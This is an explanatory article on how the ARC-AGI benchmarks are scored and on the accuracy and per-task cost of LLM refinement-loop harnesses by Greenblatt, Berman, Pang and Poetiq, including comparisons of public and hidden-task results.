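# Scores and per-task cost of LLM refinement loops on ARC-AGI

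## How ARC-AGI is scored and what a refinement loop does

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a collection of grid puzzles that researchers use to test AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set in 2019 to test how a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the puzzles, runs a yearly contest and keeps a public table of scores.

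Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2025). From 2024 on, a few developers got much better results without training a model. They wrote code that asks a commercial language model for candidate rules, tests each one against the example pairs and sends the failures back for repair. The code is called the harness, the model it calls is the base model, and the cycle of proposing, testing and revising is a refinement loop. The best-known systems of this type are two by Jeremy Berman, one by Eric Pang and one by the company Poetiq. Comparing them takes care because different people tested them on different puzzles, and a price per puzzle covers less than it seems to.

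### The task and its two editions

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a miniature task on 2×2 grids. In each of its three examples, the input has one coloured cell and three blank ones, and all four cells of the output have that colour. The test input has one coloured cell, in a corner and a colour that none of the examples used. Most people see the answer at once. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, usually with about three example pairs. The task files store each grid as lists of integers.

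The solver may submit two answers for each test input, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules give credit only if one of them matches the correct grid exactly in size, position and colour. An answer with 899 of 900 cells right gets no credit. The second attempt is allowed partly because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and partly in case the puzzles contain mistakes.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 in the same format but with harder tasks. Many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need a single idea, such as "objects fall down". *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer task in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In other tasks, the rule changes with context (the colour of an outline decides which side a shape goes to), or a symbol has a meaning that can only be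 learned from the examples. The designers also dropped the tasks that entrants in a 2020 contest had solved, mostly by brute-force program search. Together, those entrants had solved 49% of the contest's hidden tasks.

AI models scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model at its medium setting scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Readers therefore need to know which edition a score comes from to interpret it.

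### What people score

Human performance on ARC-AGI-2 can defensibly be reported as either 100% or 60%. To calibrate the set, Chollet and colleagues brought in 407 members of the public, who made 13,405 attempts at test inputs and succeeded in 62% of them. Those attempts included many on tasks the team later discarded. The team kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test inputs within two tries, so the 100% figure follows from the selection rule. It pools results across people and is a poor guide to how any one person would do.

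For the remaining tasks, the same researchers give a human success rate of 66% when they count test inputs and 75% when they aggregate by task. ARC Prize (2025) listed the average person at 60% when it announced the new set. A system that scored 65% would beat the average human by ARC Prize's figure but not by either of the researchers' figures.

The best human data for ARC-AGI-1 come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested 1,729 online workers on the public tasks. On the harder evaluation tasks, they averaged 64.2% with three attempts and 60.2% with two. Roughly ten people tried each task, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. ARC Prize's launch table lists the average person at 64.2% and describes its scores as two-attempt results, but that number matches the three-attempt average. The fair comparison for a machine with two guesses is 60.2%.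 Two people whom Chollet's team tested on the private tasks scored much higher, at 97% and 98%.

The near-identical averages don't show that the two editions are equally hard for people, because the groups were tested under different conditions. The ARC-AGI-1 group worked online for a small flat fee, while the ARC-AGI-2 group worked in a conference room for $5 per solved task. Solving times are not a reliable comparison either. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, but the online workers averaged more than six minutes per attempt on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks.

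### Public, semi-private and private tasks

Both editions have a large public training set, which teaches the format, and three sets for evaluation.

| Evaluation set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who has access | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 400 tasks | 120 tasks | Anyone | The developer |
| Semi-private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | ARC Prize; model providers receive the tasks during a run | ARC Prize |
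| Private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | A few trusted people | ARC Prize, through its contest on the Kaggle platform |

Contest entries run without internet access, so they can't use a harness that calls a commercial model. Semi-private scores are therefore the best available evidence for refinement loops. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the developer submits a notebook that runs with one click. ARC Prize swaps in the hidden tasks, pays for the model calls and runs the notebook once, with limits of 12 hours and $10,000. Plain models get a simpler test in which they receive the task and return a grid, without tools or a chance to revise their answer.

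On ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier than the hidden ones. An entry by Ekin Akyürek's team, which retrained a small model on each puzzle's examples, scored 62.8% on public tasks and 47.5% on semi-private ones. ARC Prize rejects an ARC-AGI-1 score if the public and semi-private results differ by more than 10 points. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers matched the evaluation sets so that human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them, and ARC Prize allows a gap of up to 3 points.

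A public score is less reliable than a hidden one, even when the two sets of tasks are matched in difficulty. A developer can read the public tasks while writing prompts, try many versions and publish the best result. The tasks and their answers are also on the internet, so they can end up in a base model's training data. The AI company Imbue reported public-set results for its own loop in *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) and cautioned that they were not fully comparable with the official table.

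Scores also vary by chance. With 120 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs. If we treat the public and semi-private sets as independent draws, chance alone would often make a system's two scores differ by more than 3 points. A small gap between them is therefore weak evidence of tuning, and a two-point lead over a rival does little to show that a system is better.

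Models may have an advantage even on hidden tasks. ARC Prize requires model providers not to retain the semi-private puzzles, but concedes that some may leak over time. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) also report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. They infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, and that practice on public puzzles now helps with hidden ones because the two are so similar. They could not tell how much it helps, but a harness built on such a model has the same advantage.

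### Cost per task

Cost per task is the model-usage bill for a run divided by the number of tasks attempted, whether or not they were solved. ARC Prize calculates it from retail prices and publishes it because a search can nearly always score higher with more spending.

The official table uses cost per task, which makes a cheap system that fails most tasks look more economical than it would by cost per solved task. For example, a harness that costs $600 to run on 120 tasks and solves 30 costs $5 per task but $20 per solved task. If a second harness costs $1,200 on the same tasks and solves 90, its cost per task is higher, at $10, even though each solved task costs only about $13.

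The per-task cost covers only the final run. It excludes the developer's time, the model calls used to build and debug the harness, and every failed version. It also excludes earlier training, since ARC Prize caps spending on the run but not on training a model beforehand. Because the figure is based on retail prices, it falls whenever a provider cuts its rates, even if the method hasn't changed.

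The human figure in ARC Prize's launch table, $17 per task, includes show-up fees of $115 to $150 per person on top of the $5 rewards. ARC Prize thinks the true cost of human work is closer to $2 to $5 per task.

### The loop, on an invented task

In an ARC-AGI harness, a candidate is one proposed rule for one task, written as a Python function or as instructions in English. The example pairs supply the feedback, because the harness has their correct outputs and can check a Python candidate by running it. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes the usual fitness score, which first counts the example grids that a candidate reproduces perfectly and then counts the correct cells in the others.

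In a made-up task on 5×5 grids, each example input is black except for one coloured cell, and in the output the colour runs from that cell straight down to the bottom edge. The coloured cell is in row 1 in one example, row 2 in another and row 4 in the third. The base model has to guess the rule and proposes two candidates. Candidate A colours the cell's entire column. Candidate B copies the colour only into the cell directly below.

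| Candidate | Start in row 1 | Start in row 2 | Start in row 4 | Whole grids | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: colour the entire column | Correct | 1 cell wrong | 3 cells wrong | 1 of 3 | 71 of 75 |
| B: copy once, downward | 3 cells wrong | 2 cells wrong | Correct | 1 of 3 | 70 of 75 |
| A after revision | Correct | Correct | Correct | 3 of 3 | 75 of 75 |

The candidates get the same number of whole grids right, but A wins because it gets one more cell right. The harness sends A back to the model with A's output grids and the correct ones. All of A's errors are above the starting cell, so the model rewrites the rule to colour only from that cell down. The new version fits all three examples, so the loop stops. If it had failed, the harness would have repeated the process, up to a preset limit.

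Cell counts are a crude guide because a candidate that returned every input unchanged would get 67 of the 75 cells right without applying the rule. This is a good reason to count fully correct grids first.

The harness then applies the finished rule to the test input. Suppose this grid has a yellow cell in row 1 and a grey cell further down the same column. The yellow could run over the grey or stop above it. None of the three example pairs has an obstacle, so both versions of the rule fit them all and get the same perfect fitness score. If the finished rule runs over the grey but the puzzle's author meant the colour to stop, the harness submits a wrong grid. The second attempt helps only if the harness has kept a candidate that handles the obstacle differently.

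Imbue describes a real task where this happens. All three examples have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left, but one test input has a yellow line that stops short of the full height, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red passes every example and fails the test. To counter this, Imbue based a small part of the fitness score on how simple the code was and on a language model's opinion of whether the rule would carry over to the test inputs. *MADIL* (2025), which describes a different program-search system, reports 21 training tasks on which the search found a program that fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer on at least one test input. The risk was higher when there were fewer examples.

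Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built the forerunner of these harnesses in June 2024. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes a system that had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs per task, then make about 3,000 attempts to repair the 12 most promising failures. The system chose its answers by majority vote among the programs that fitted the examples. It generated about 8,000 programs per task in total, but with only one round of revision. On 100 public tasks, with three guesses each, that round raised the score from 37% to 50% (48% with two guesses). Greenblatt planned to use fewer samples for the official test, and ARC Prize measured 43% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o alone scored 5% with a single attempt. Development took six days and about $40,000 in model fees. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* now lists the same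 sum as the entry's cost, though the rules capped a run at $10,000. Chollet and colleagues estimated that the same approach could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, which would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks.

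## Berman's and Pang's verified runs

Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 system gave its programs a single round of repairs. Jeremy Berman, co-founder of the startup Params, read Greenblatt's account and built a loop with several rounds, which took first place on ARC Prize's public leaderboard in December 2024. He set a new record in September 2025 with a redesigned system. That month Eric Pang, who had built on Berman's first system, came close to Berman's new scores for much less money. ARC Prize ran all three systems on semi-private tasks.

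### Berman's first system: Python functions

In 2024 Berman used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write candidate rules as Python functions. The harness ranked the functions by fitness score and selected the best ones as "parents". It then put a parent into a new prompt and asked the model for improved versions, or "offspring". Each prompt showed the grids in four forms (dimensions, an image, a text drawing and a nested list of integers), because Berman got the best accuracy with all four. He found that the exact wording of the instruction to reason step by step hardly mattered, and that the choice of solved example in the prompt mattered more.

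The search began with 50 functions. If any of them reproduced every example, the harness took the best two and stopped, which saved money on easy tasks. Otherwise it generated 200 more. If those failed too, it ran two parallel tracks, one with a single parent in each prompt and the other with several.

| Step | Prompts | Functions per prompt | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, shared by both tracks | 1 | 250 | 250 |
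| Single parent, second generation | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Single parent, third generation | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Single parent, fourth generation | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Pooled parents, second generation | 5 (assumed) | 5 | 25 |
| Pooled parents, third generation | 5 (assumed) | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 31 | | 450 |

Berman reports a total of 31 prompts and "up to 500" functions. He doesn't say how many pooled prompts the harness generated per round, but five per round would give exactly 31 prompts. That would also give 450 functions, so his 500 is probably a rounded upper limit.

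Pooling addresses a weakness of ranking by score. In Berman's illustration, 30 functions solve the first two examples of a task, one function solves only the third, and none solves all three. A harness that keeps the ten best will take them all from the group of 30 and discard the one function that solved the third example, along with whatever it had captured about the rule. To prevent this, the pooled track put the three best functions for each example into one prompt, so that the model could try to write a single function combining their ideas.

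Pooled prompts are longer, though, so they cost more, and language models tend to miss more details in long prompts. Berman reasoned that if pooling doubled the cost of a prompt but improved accuracy by only 30%, running the cheaper prompt twice might be better value, so he kept both tracks. At the end, the harness chose the two best functions from either track that gave different answers to the test input.

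Berman's system scored 53.6% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. Berman's system scored 58.5% on the public tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues, and the 4.9-point difference between its two scores is within the 10 points that ARC Prize allows.

The comparison with 14% slightly overstates the loop's benefit, because the plain model had one attempt per test input and Berman's system had two. The models may also have differed. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* already listed the 14% when the leaderboard opened, while Berman used the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was the latest at the time of his run. These differences probably explain only a small part of the gap of almost 40 points. But the gap also combines the effects of writing code, checking it on the examples,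 sampling hundreds of times and revising the results.

Berman tested what revision adds by giving two versions of the system 200 model calls each on 60 training tasks. One version wrote 200 functions in a single generation and solved 42 tasks. The other wrote four generations of 50 functions and solved 45.

Three tasks is a small difference. Suppose the four-generation version solved every task the other did, plus three more. If chance alone decided which version solved each of those three, the same version would solve all three one time in four.

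Berman also notes that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the second, third or fourth generation. The first 50 functions therefore solved the other 26 tasks. In the single-generation version, the first 50 functions presumably did about as well, and the 150 fresh guesses that followed brought the total to 42. So 150 revised functions added 19 tasks, compared with about 16 for 150 fresh ones. The 19 later solutions are therefore not strong evidence for revision, and the experiment is consistent with a modest benefit or none. Berman had a testing budget of about $3,000, which was too little for a larger trial.

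### Berman's second system: English instructions

His record lasted two weeks. Berman recalls in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that a preview of OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% at $200 per task. His 2025 system used Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI. He kept the evolutionary design but had the model write its candidate rules as plain English instructions. For the invented puzzle with the falling colour, an instruction might be "Find the coloured cell and extend its colour straight down to the bottom edge."

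Berman switched from Python to English because he thought Python was unsuited to ARC-AGI-2. Many of the benchmark's rules depend on context or on recognising a loosely defined pattern. He expected code for such rules to be long and fragile, whereas they can be stated briefly in English.

A computer can't run an English instruction directly, so Berman had other Grok 4 calls apply each instruction to the example inputs, and the harness compared their grids with the correct ones. A Python function gives the same output every time and costs almost nothing to run, but a model following written instructions costs money at each step and can make mistakes. A low fitness score may therefore come from a bad rule or from a good rule carried out badly. Such mistakes can also make the final answer wrong. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis judged that English programs would not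 work with any model weaker than Grok 4.

The search had three stages:

1. Grok 4 wrote 30 instructions. If one of them reproduced all the examples, the search ended.
2. Otherwise, the harness asked for one revision of each of the five best. The prompt showed the grids that the instruction had produced, the correct grids and a text comparison that marked the wrong cells.
3. If there was still no perfect candidate, the harness put the five best instructions into one pooled prompt and asked for five new ones.

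Pooling was the last step and played a smaller part than in 2024. Berman found that on many tasks a prompt with more than two instructions exceeded Grok 4's token limit, because the model produces so much reasoning. The longer prompts also sometimes made its reasoning worse.

The schedule yields at most 40 instructions. Berman puts the number of prompts at 36, which would be consistent with one prompt for each of the first 30 instructions, one for each of five individual revisions, and one pooled prompt. His 2024 total of 31 is not comparable with 36 because it counted all 250 first guesses as one prompt. Neither 36 nor 40 includes the calls that check the instructions. If each checking call handles one grid, testing 40 instructions on a task with three examples takes up to 120 more calls.

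The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task. It scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize lists a total cost of $3,648 for the run, which works out to $30.40 per task over 120 tasks.

Berman's $8.42 per task is the cost of his ARC-AGI-1 run. The ARC-AGI-2 run cost 3.6 times as much. People often attach the $8.42 to the ARC-AGI-2 score, an easy mistake because Berman announced both scores in one sentence and gave a price only for ARC-AGI-1. Much of the difference in cost probably comes from the stopping rule. The system stops when it finds a perfect instruction, which on easier tasks is often among the first 30. A task it can't solve goes through all three stages, and every check adds to the cost.

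### Pang's library of programs

Both of Berman's systems started every task from scratch. Pang thought this was wasteful because ARC-AGI puzzles draw on the same ideas, so a system that has worked out gravity in one puzzle should be able to reuse it in later ones.

He took the remedy from DreamCoder, a program-writing system from 2020 that starts with basic functions its users write by hand. In its "wake" phase, a neural network combines these functions to solve tasks. In its "sleep" phases, the system extracts routines that its solutions share, adds them to a library and retrains the network. Mikel Bober-Irizar and Soumya Banerjee had already tried the approach on ARC-AGI-1 with 77 handwritten functions and scored 4.5% on the public evaluation tasks.

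Pang kept DreamCoder's growing library but dropped most of its other features. His library started empty, a commercial language model wrote the programs in Python, and he didn't need to train a network. His system stored whole programs without breaking them down into shared parts, so the term "program abstraction library", which Chollet and colleagues use for it, fits DreamCoder better.

For each new task, the harness ran the stored programs on the example pairs. It scored each program by adding the number of examples the program reproduced to its average share of correct cells. It then drew two programs at random, favoring those with higher scores. Pang set the odds with the softmax function, which in its standard form makes a program's chance of being drawn proportional to *e* raised to its score. One more correct example therefore makes a program about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.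 Pang preferred this to always taking the top two because it sometimes selects other programs.

The prompt to Grok 4 included the two programs and the differences between their outputs and the correct grids. Grok 4 then wrote new programs for the task, and the best one was added to the library, even if it failed some of the examples.

Pang first ran the system once through the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, with one program per task. Some calls timed out or returned invalid code, so this left him with a library of 538 programs. On the semi-private tasks, the system made two passes and wrote five programs per task in each pass, so each task took ten calls. The library kept growing during the test, so by the second pass it contained a program written for the same task, which would usually score well on the task's examples. The second pass could therefore act as a round of revision,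 much like Berman's.

Pang chose these settings after trials on 40 random training tasks from ARC-AGI-1, with five passes and one program per task in each pass. Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better than older models. Showing the model how a program's output differed from the correct grid also helped considerably. Pang got promising results from a neural network that picked programs from the library, but he left it out because the official test has a time limit. With only 40 tasks, each one changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, so the trials were suitable only for finding large effects. They also don't establish how much a library of 538 programs helps on hidden tasks.

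Kellogg (2025), in *the top 2 ARC entries are by individuals*, cites Pang's results as 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.56 per task and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $3.97 per task. The ARC-AGI-2 figure of $3.97 is consistent with the $476 total that ARC Prize lists for 120 tasks.

| System | Edition | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 79.6% | $8.42 | about $11 |
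| Pang 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 77.1% | $2.56 | about $3 |
| Berman 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 29.4% | $30.40 | about $103 |
| Pang 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 26.0% | $3.97 | about $15 |

Berman's lead on ARC-AGI-2 is about four tasks out of 120, which chance could easily produce, and he spent nearly eight times as much per task. Because both men used Grok 4, their runs are the closest we have to a test of English against Python. They give little support to Berman's view that Python had reached its limit. Any advantage English has on the harder puzzles was small here and expensive. A proper test would give both languages the same search method and the same budget.

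Pang compared efficiency by counting calls per task, which is only a rough measure. His system made ten, against 500 for Berman's first system and 8,000 for Greenblatt's, and he acknowledged that those systems used older models. A call to Grok 4 also uses much more computation than a call to those models, because Grok 4 reasons at length before it writes any code. Pang's calls cost about 26 cents each on ARC-AGI-1, while he estimated Berman's Claude calls at about 6 cents.

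### Whether Pang's bill includes the library

The $476 almost certainly leaves out the cost of building the library. Context7's *ARC-AGI*, a machine-written summary of Pang's original code, describes an option that loads the finished library before a test begins. If ARC Prize used it, it would have paid only for the calls that followed, which its rules allow.

The missing cost of building Pang's library is probably a few hundred dollars. On ARC-AGI-2, Pang's run made about 1,200 calls for $476, or 40 cents each. Building the library took about 1,000 calls, which would have cost between $260 and $400 at 26 to 40 cents each. Adding that whole sum to the ARC-AGI-2 run raises its cost per task from $3.97 to between $6 and $7.30, still far below Berman's $30.40. The library's cost per task also falls with use, because any number of later tasks can use the same library.

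### The costs listed for the 2024 entries

ARC Prize also lists costs for two older systems, $2,900 for Berman's first entry and $40,000 for Greenblatt's. Neither figure appears to be the actual cost of the official run. Greenblatt's is four times the $10,000 limit, which Berman understood to cover 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks, an average of $20 per task. Berman's $2,900 for the 100 semi-private tasks would be $29 per task, which could fit within the limit only if the public tasks cost far less.

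The figures probably come from Pang, who estimated the earlier systems' cost per task to show how efficient his own was. For Berman, he multiplied 500 functions by $0.058, the leaderboard's cost per task for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model with the same prices as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got $29. For Greenblatt, he multiplied the 8,000 programs per task reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* by GPT-4o's $0.05 and got $400. For 100 tasks, these estimates total exactly $2,900 and $40,000. ARC Prize takes the costs on its community leaderboard from a file that accompanies each entry, and whoever prepared the files for these two may have used Pang's numbers.

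The leaderboard could instead be listing development costs, since Greenblatt spent about $40,000 developing his system and Berman's budget for experiments was about $3,000. Pang's estimates fit better because they match both leaderboard figures to the dollar, but that evidence is circumstantial.

If the figures are Pang's, they are probably too high, because he assumed that each system generated its maximum number of programs on every task. Berman's system stopped after 50 functions on easy tasks, and Greenblatt planned to use fewer samples in the official test than in his own. Pang himself suspected that his estimates were too low, since both systems used longer prompts than the plain models whose prices he used. For the cost of Berman's first system, the rules are a more reliable guide than the leaderboard. Berman reported that his entry met the requirements, so it cost at most $20 per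 task on average across the 500 tasks.

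## Poetiq's 54% on hidden tasks and its public runs

Two months after Berman's and Pang's runs, the startup Poetiq announced a refinement loop built on Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model that Google had just released. ARC Prize ran the loop on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and confirmed a score of 54% in early December 2025. That is nearly twice Berman's score for almost the same cost per task, though Berman used an older model.

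Poetiq has also announced higher scores and lower costs, but those come from its own runs on public tasks.

### How the solver works

Poetiq published the solver's code, and Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025) explains how to rerun its Gemini 3 results on the public tasks. The solver writes its candidates in Python, as Pang's did, but it has no library and never merges several programs into one. A single run on a task goes like this:

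1. The harness shows Gemini 3 Pro the example pairs in shuffled order, and the model writes a program.
2. The harness runs the program on the example inputs and compares the results with the correct grids.
3. If any example fails, the harness sends the errors back and the model writes a new program.
4. The run ends when a program reproduces every example. Failing that, it ends after ten rounds and returns the best program so far.

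The limit of ten comes from the settings file that Poetiq (2025) released with the code. Judging by the names of the other settings, each revision request includes up to five earlier programs, arranged from worst to best. Poetiq calls the decision to stop "self-auditing", according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). On ARC-AGI, that decision can be a simple check against the examples.

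The solver can do several of these runs in parallel. Poetiq calls them "experts", but they use the same model and prompts and differ only in their random seeds. The settings file offers three versions, Gemini-3-a, Gemini-3-b and Gemini-3-c, with one, two and eight parallel runs respectively. The largest version can therefore write up to 80 programs per task.

The runs don't share programs, and the harness combines their results only in a final vote, using code that Hale (2025) added to Poetiq's repository. The harness groups programs that produce identical answers to the test inputs. Groups with at least one program that passed all the examples come first, ranked by size. A program that failed an example still counts as a vote if its answer matches that of a program that passed.

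Suppose eight runs produce these results on a task with one test input:

| Answer to the test input | Programs that passed every example | Programs that failed an example | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid P | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Grid Q | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grid R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

P and R rank first and second, and the harness can submit them as its two attempts. If only votes from passing programs counted, Q would have replaced R. Counting votes from failing programs makes sense when a program applies the right general rule but mishandles an odd detail in one example. It can also favor a wrong answer, since eight copies of one model may make the same mistake.

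The vote partly addresses the problem of rules that fit every example but fail the test. A single run would stop at the first program that passed the examples, even if its rule was wrong. Eight runs can find different rules that pass, and the ranking puts one answer from each group ahead of any duplicates, so the two attempts are different grids whenever the runs produce more than one.

### The verified run

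ARC Prize measured Poetiq's score on the hidden tasks at 54%, at a cost of $30.57 per task. ARC Prize (2025) rounds this cost to $30 in one place and $31 in another. The previous leader was Gemini 3 Deep Think, with 45% at $77.16 per task.

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for much longer before it answers. Chollet and colleagues found that on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) and Deep Think used 138,000. They regard such long reasoning as a form of refinement, since the model proposes ideas, checks them and corrects itself. The comparison was thus between a loop inside Google's product and one that Poetiq had built around it. Poetiq's loop had the advantage of running its programs, while ARC Prize tests plain models without tools.

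| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task | Bill for 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | about $57 | about $3,670 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 | about $171 | about $9,260 |

Poetiq's lead is about 11 tasks out of 120. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in six. The true probability is probably lower because both systems were tested on the same tasks, but one run each isn't enough to tell which was more accurate.

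Poetiq's cost advantage looks more secure, though Deep Think's price was probably an estimate. A footnote to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks some costs as provisional and based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, which would fit a preview of Deep Think that had not yet been priced. To match Poetiq's cost, Deep Think would have had to cost less than half the estimate. By February 2026 an updated Deep Think had passed Poetiq's score, reaching 84.6% at $13.62 per task, as Imbue noted.

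### "Fewer than two requests"

TechTalks also explains the 54% result partly by citing Poetiq's statement that its system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average. Poetiq made that statement about its ARC-AGI-1 results, and it can't be true of the 54% run. With fewer than two requests per task, each request would have cost more than $15, while Gemini 3 Pro without the loop cost $0.81 for a whole task.

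The bill also gives a clue about which version of the solver ARC Prize ran, which the settings file does not specify. The table shows the average cost per call implied by the bill if every run used all ten rounds on every task.

| Version | Parallel runs | Most programs per task | Cost per call needed to reach $30.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-a | 1 | 10 | $3.06 |
| Gemini-3-b | 2 | 20 | $1.53 |
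| Gemini-3-c | 8 | 80 | $0.38 |

A solver with eight parallel runs makes at least eight requests per task, even if every first program works. This version is consistent with the bill, which at $0.81 per call covers about 38 calls, or nearly five per run. The two smaller versions would need calls that cost far more than $0.81, even on easy tasks, where a run should stop early. Retries of failed requests could change these numbers, but probably not enough to make the smaller versions fit.

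The statement is more believable for a single run on ARC-AGI-1, where the first or second program often passes. Poetiq also reports a system built on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), it solved over 40% of ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per task. That price leaves little room for long searches, but it doesn't show how much the solver spends with Gemini 3 Pro on harder puzzles.

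### From public tasks to hidden ones

The news site Aigazine gives Poetiq's public score on ARC-AGI-2 as 61%, seven points above the verified result. The Decoder likewise reported in November that the system had passed the human average of 60%.

Poetiq had warned that it expected its systems to do significantly worse on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks than on its public ones, as many language models had in the company's own analysis. It expected a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2 because that benchmark's sets were "more tightly calibrated". ARC-AGI-2's designers did match the sets for difficulty, so harder hidden tasks are unlikely to explain the seven-point drop.

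Contamination is a more plausible explanation. Poetiq said it had never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but conceded the companies behind the base models might have. Poetiq may also have tuned its prompts and settings to the public tasks.

Chance could also explain the whole gap. For two independent sets of 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points at these scores, so a gap of seven points or more would occur about one time in four.

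The two scores may come from different systems. Aigazine and TechTalks say the winning entry combined Gemini 3 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but ARC Prize lists only Gemini 3 Pro, and the published settings use no other model. If GPT-5.1 contributed to the 61%, leaving it out explains part of the drop.

Whatever its cause, the seven-point gap between Poetiq's public and hidden scores is larger than the three-point difference ARC Prize now accepts for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize still cites Poetiq's entry as an example for other developers, but cautions that entries it verified earlier may not meet all its current criteria. The hidden score is valid either way. The gap is a reason to discount Poetiq's other public scores, but it isn't enough to determine by how much.

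### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2

Poetiq tried the same approach with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and reported accuracy close to that of the Gemini version at about $60 per task, double the Gemini version's cost. Chollet and colleagues repeat this result but attribute it to Poetiq. The phrase "cost of the harness" can be misleading, because most of the cost depends on the model inside it.

In late December 2025, Poetiq announced a score of 75% on the public tasks at under $8 per task, using GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, X-High. The score was 21 points higher than in the verified run, and the cost per task was about a quarter of that run's. Poetiq said X-High was probably cheaper than the next setting down because the model reached correct answers sooner, which would let the loop stop earlier.

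Unlike the 54% run, the 75% run used public tasks, a newer base model, and a revised prompt and code. Poetiq stressed that GPT-5.2 had received no special training for the puzzles. But ARC Prize tested the solver before these revisions, so its verification doesn't cover the 75% score. If the new system lost seven points on hidden tasks, it would score 68%, still well above 54%, though that estimate relies on only one earlier gap.

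| Poetiq's system | Tasks | Who ran it | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | ARC Prize | 54% | $30.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, possibly with GPT-5.1 | Public | Poetiq | 61% | Not comparable |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Poetiq's own test | Poetiq | Close to the Gemini version | about $60 |
| GPT-5.2 X-High, revised solver | Public | Poetiq | 75% | under $8 |

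The Decoder called 75% "well beyond" human performance, comparing it with ARC Prize's human average of 60%. But 75% only equals the human score that Chollet's team found when counting by task. Even the 54% may beat the average person. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts average human performance on the semi-private tasks at 53% or lower, because an average of nine or ten people tried each task and about 4.8 solved it.

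That estimate depends heavily on how many people tried each task. The researchers recorded 13,405 attempts on a pool of 1,848 test inputs, or about 7.3 each. Dividing 4.8 by 7.3 gives 66%, which matches the rate they report when counting by test input. The tasks they kept may have had more attempts than the rest of the pool, so the lower estimate could still be right, but it is a weak basis for saying that Poetiq's verified run beat people.

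### What a hidden score can miss

Hidden tasks guard against memorised answers, but less well against training on similar puzzles. Chollet's team call the effect of such training "knowledge overfitting" and think it is happening on both editions of ARC-AGI, whether accidentally or deliberately. Their evidence is that Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code without being prompted to.

Gemini 3 Pro is in the same model family and was probably trained on much of the same data, so some of Poetiq's 54% may reflect earlier exposure to the format. This affects the comparison with Deep Think less, since both systems would benefit.

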